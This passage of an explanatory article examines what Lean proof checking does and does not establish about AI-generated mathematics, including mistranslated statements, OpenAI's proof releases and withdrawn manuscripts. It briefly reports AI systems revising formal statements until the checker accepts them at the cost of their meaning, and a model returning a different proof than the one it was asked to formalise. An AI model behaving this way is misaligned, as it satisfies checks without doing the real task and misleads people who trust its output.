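The kernel receives only the finished proof, so the proof's validity doesn't depend on whether the model guessed it, copied it or failed many times first. It also doesn't depend on whether the model has an internal representation of truth, like those researchers have looked for with probes on arithmetic statements.

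A developer can therefore let an unreliable model keep trying. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which an AI system drafts a Lean proof guided by the written proof, Lean checks the draft, and the system revises it until Lean accepts it.

The model and kernel together do well on Nozick's if-false condition. A theorem couldn't have been false, so it makes more sense to ask whether the procedure would produce an accepted proof of a false statement. It wouldn't, unless the axioms contradict each other or the kernel has a bug. The kernel could have a bug, but it is small enough for people to examine closely. The procedure does worse on the if-true condition, because many of the problems the model failed to solve presumably have provable answers.

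### Gaps and extra assumptions

Lean has a keyword, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof. It lets mathematicians write the outline first, and Lean processes the file with a warning. A user can also declare a new axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, and a false axiom such as 1 = 2 would let someone prove anything.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post, recommends checking a Lean proof for both, and for a command called "native_decide", which extends trust from the kernel to the program that compiles the code. These checks are easy, because Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. According to noze, the proofs in an earlier OpenAI release, from August 2026, declare only Lean's three standard axioms.

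### Proving the wrong statement

It's harder to check that the formal statement has the same meaning as the English one. The Goldbach conjecture, which mathematicians tried to prove for more than 250 years without success, states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone writes the conclusion in Lean as

```
∃ p q : Nat, n = p + q
```

and forgets to require that p and q are prime. The proof is then trivial, because p can be n and q can be 0. Lean would accept it, even if its author named the theorem "goldbach".

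*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such mistranslations occur. The researchers had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. Their own system, an agent built on GPT-5.2, translated 87.2% of the statements into code that compiled, meaning that Lean accepted it as well formed. Two AI judges accepted only 57.7% of the 227 translations as faithful. Human reviewers then examined all 67 translations that compiled but were rejected by the judges, and confirmed 54 as errors. At least 27% of the translations that compiled were therefore wrong.

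Lean's error messages account for part of the problem. They produced most of the agent's gain in statements that compiled, but nearly half of that gain came from statements that failed the test for meaning. An agent that keeps revising until the errors disappear can end up with a statement that means something different from the original.

Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, one of the judges, accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own single-attempt translations. AI models then reviewed the newer models' 54 rejected translations and counted only 4 as real errors. One of these reviewers was Claude Opus 5.5, so it was partly checking its own work. Research papers also use newer and more complicated definitions than textbooks do.

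The error rate can be much higher among statements that a system manages to prove. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) tested small models that write Lean proofs. For one model, the study's detector flagged 9.6% of the proved statements as mistranslations on MATH-500, a standard problem set. On the harder AIME competition problems, it flagged 75% for 2024 and 87.5% for 2025. The AIME percentages seem to represent only about 12 of 16 statements and 7 of 8. The pattern still makes sense because a mistranslation can turn a hard problem into an easy one, and a weak prover will succeed mostly on easy problems.

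No program can settle whether a translation is faithful the way the kernel settles whether a proof is valid. Even Zhang and colleagues' human reviewers agreed on only 76% to 91% of one set of cases, depending on the pair of reviewers. The public leaderboard on Lean's website verifies solutions automatically but requires a careful review of each new problem statement. Google DeepMind invites contributors to fix "misformalisations" in its collection of formal statements, listed on Reservoir as *Formal Conjectures*.

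### A verified theorem with a different written proof

Even if the formal statement is right, the English proof may not match the Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The bad proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). Astra returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, which a reader could easily take as confirmation of the bad proof.

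They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's best-known mathematical result. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the company says its agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

One estimate in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs derivatives up to order m + 5. Its proof also differs, using a fourth power where the paper sums terms of size 1/(1 + |k|)³. A second estimate differs from its Lean counterpart in both bound and method.

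Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch therefore matters less for the final theorem than for anyone who wants to reuse the steps in the paper, because they can't rely on the Lean code for the stronger estimate.

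Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether any given program will ever stop, and no program can solve it. This rules out a perfect translator for every possible text, but it doesn't show how often translations of ordinary theorems go wrong, for which Zhang and colleagues' figures are more useful.

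### Whether the result is new or important

The kernel has no information about who proved a theorem first. OpenAI's August release contained ten results, each with a Lean proof. Scientific American reports that experts say two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

A valid proof may also be of little interest. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

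People can also overlook an important result at first. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* reports that outside researchers noticed in December that one of OpenAI's AI-generated proofs also solved a harder problem than the one OpenAI had set. The problem concerns the minimum complexity of certain logic circuits.

### Manuscripts without a Lean proof

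More than half of the main results in the October release had only a written proof, and OpenAI warned that some of these could contain errors. A day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

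Reports differ on who found the error. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's November article credits outside experts. The kernel is well suited to catching this kind of slip. In the earlier example, writing a − b instead of a + b would have made the proof fail.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

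The number of problems OpenAI tried matters for these results. Suppose the model solved 300 of 4,000 problems and wrote convincing but false proofs for 2% of the other 3,700, or 74 problems. If OpenAI published all the convincing proofs, about one in five would be wrong (74 of 374). If the problems were stated faithfully in Lean and Lean checked the proofs, no false proof would pass, however many problems the model tried. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

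Expert readers usually check the manuscripts that have no Lean proofs, but the writing in some of them makes this difficult. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results, and the reply called it "a serious hallucination". This reply is a reason to examine the result more closely, but it is only another model's output.

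### Other outputs that a program can check

Some answers are easy to check even when they are hard to find. If a model claims that 8,051 is 83 × 97, one multiplication settles it. A short program can also check whether a completed sudoku follows the rules.

Tests partly do for computer code what a proof checker does for mathematical proofs. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so it covers only that input. A function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year passes tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024, but gives the wrong answer for 1900. The expected result can also be wrong, in which case correct code fails the test.

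Programmers also use Lean to verify software, where a formal proof can cover every input. But they still have to state what the software should do, and that statement can leave something out, as the faulty version of Goldbach did. For example, if the statement for a sorting program requires only a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The statement must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

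Most factual claims, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia, don't follow from definitions and mathematical axioms. Someone could add this claim to Lean as an axiom, and Lean would then check proofs that used it, but it would do the same if the axiom named Sydney. Checking whether such an axiom is true requires consulting a source or observing the world.

A program can still check the reasoning in a factual answer. But Lean would have accepted the subtraction behind Gemini's wrong figure for small-boat arrivals, because the arithmetic was correct and only the starting total was wrong.
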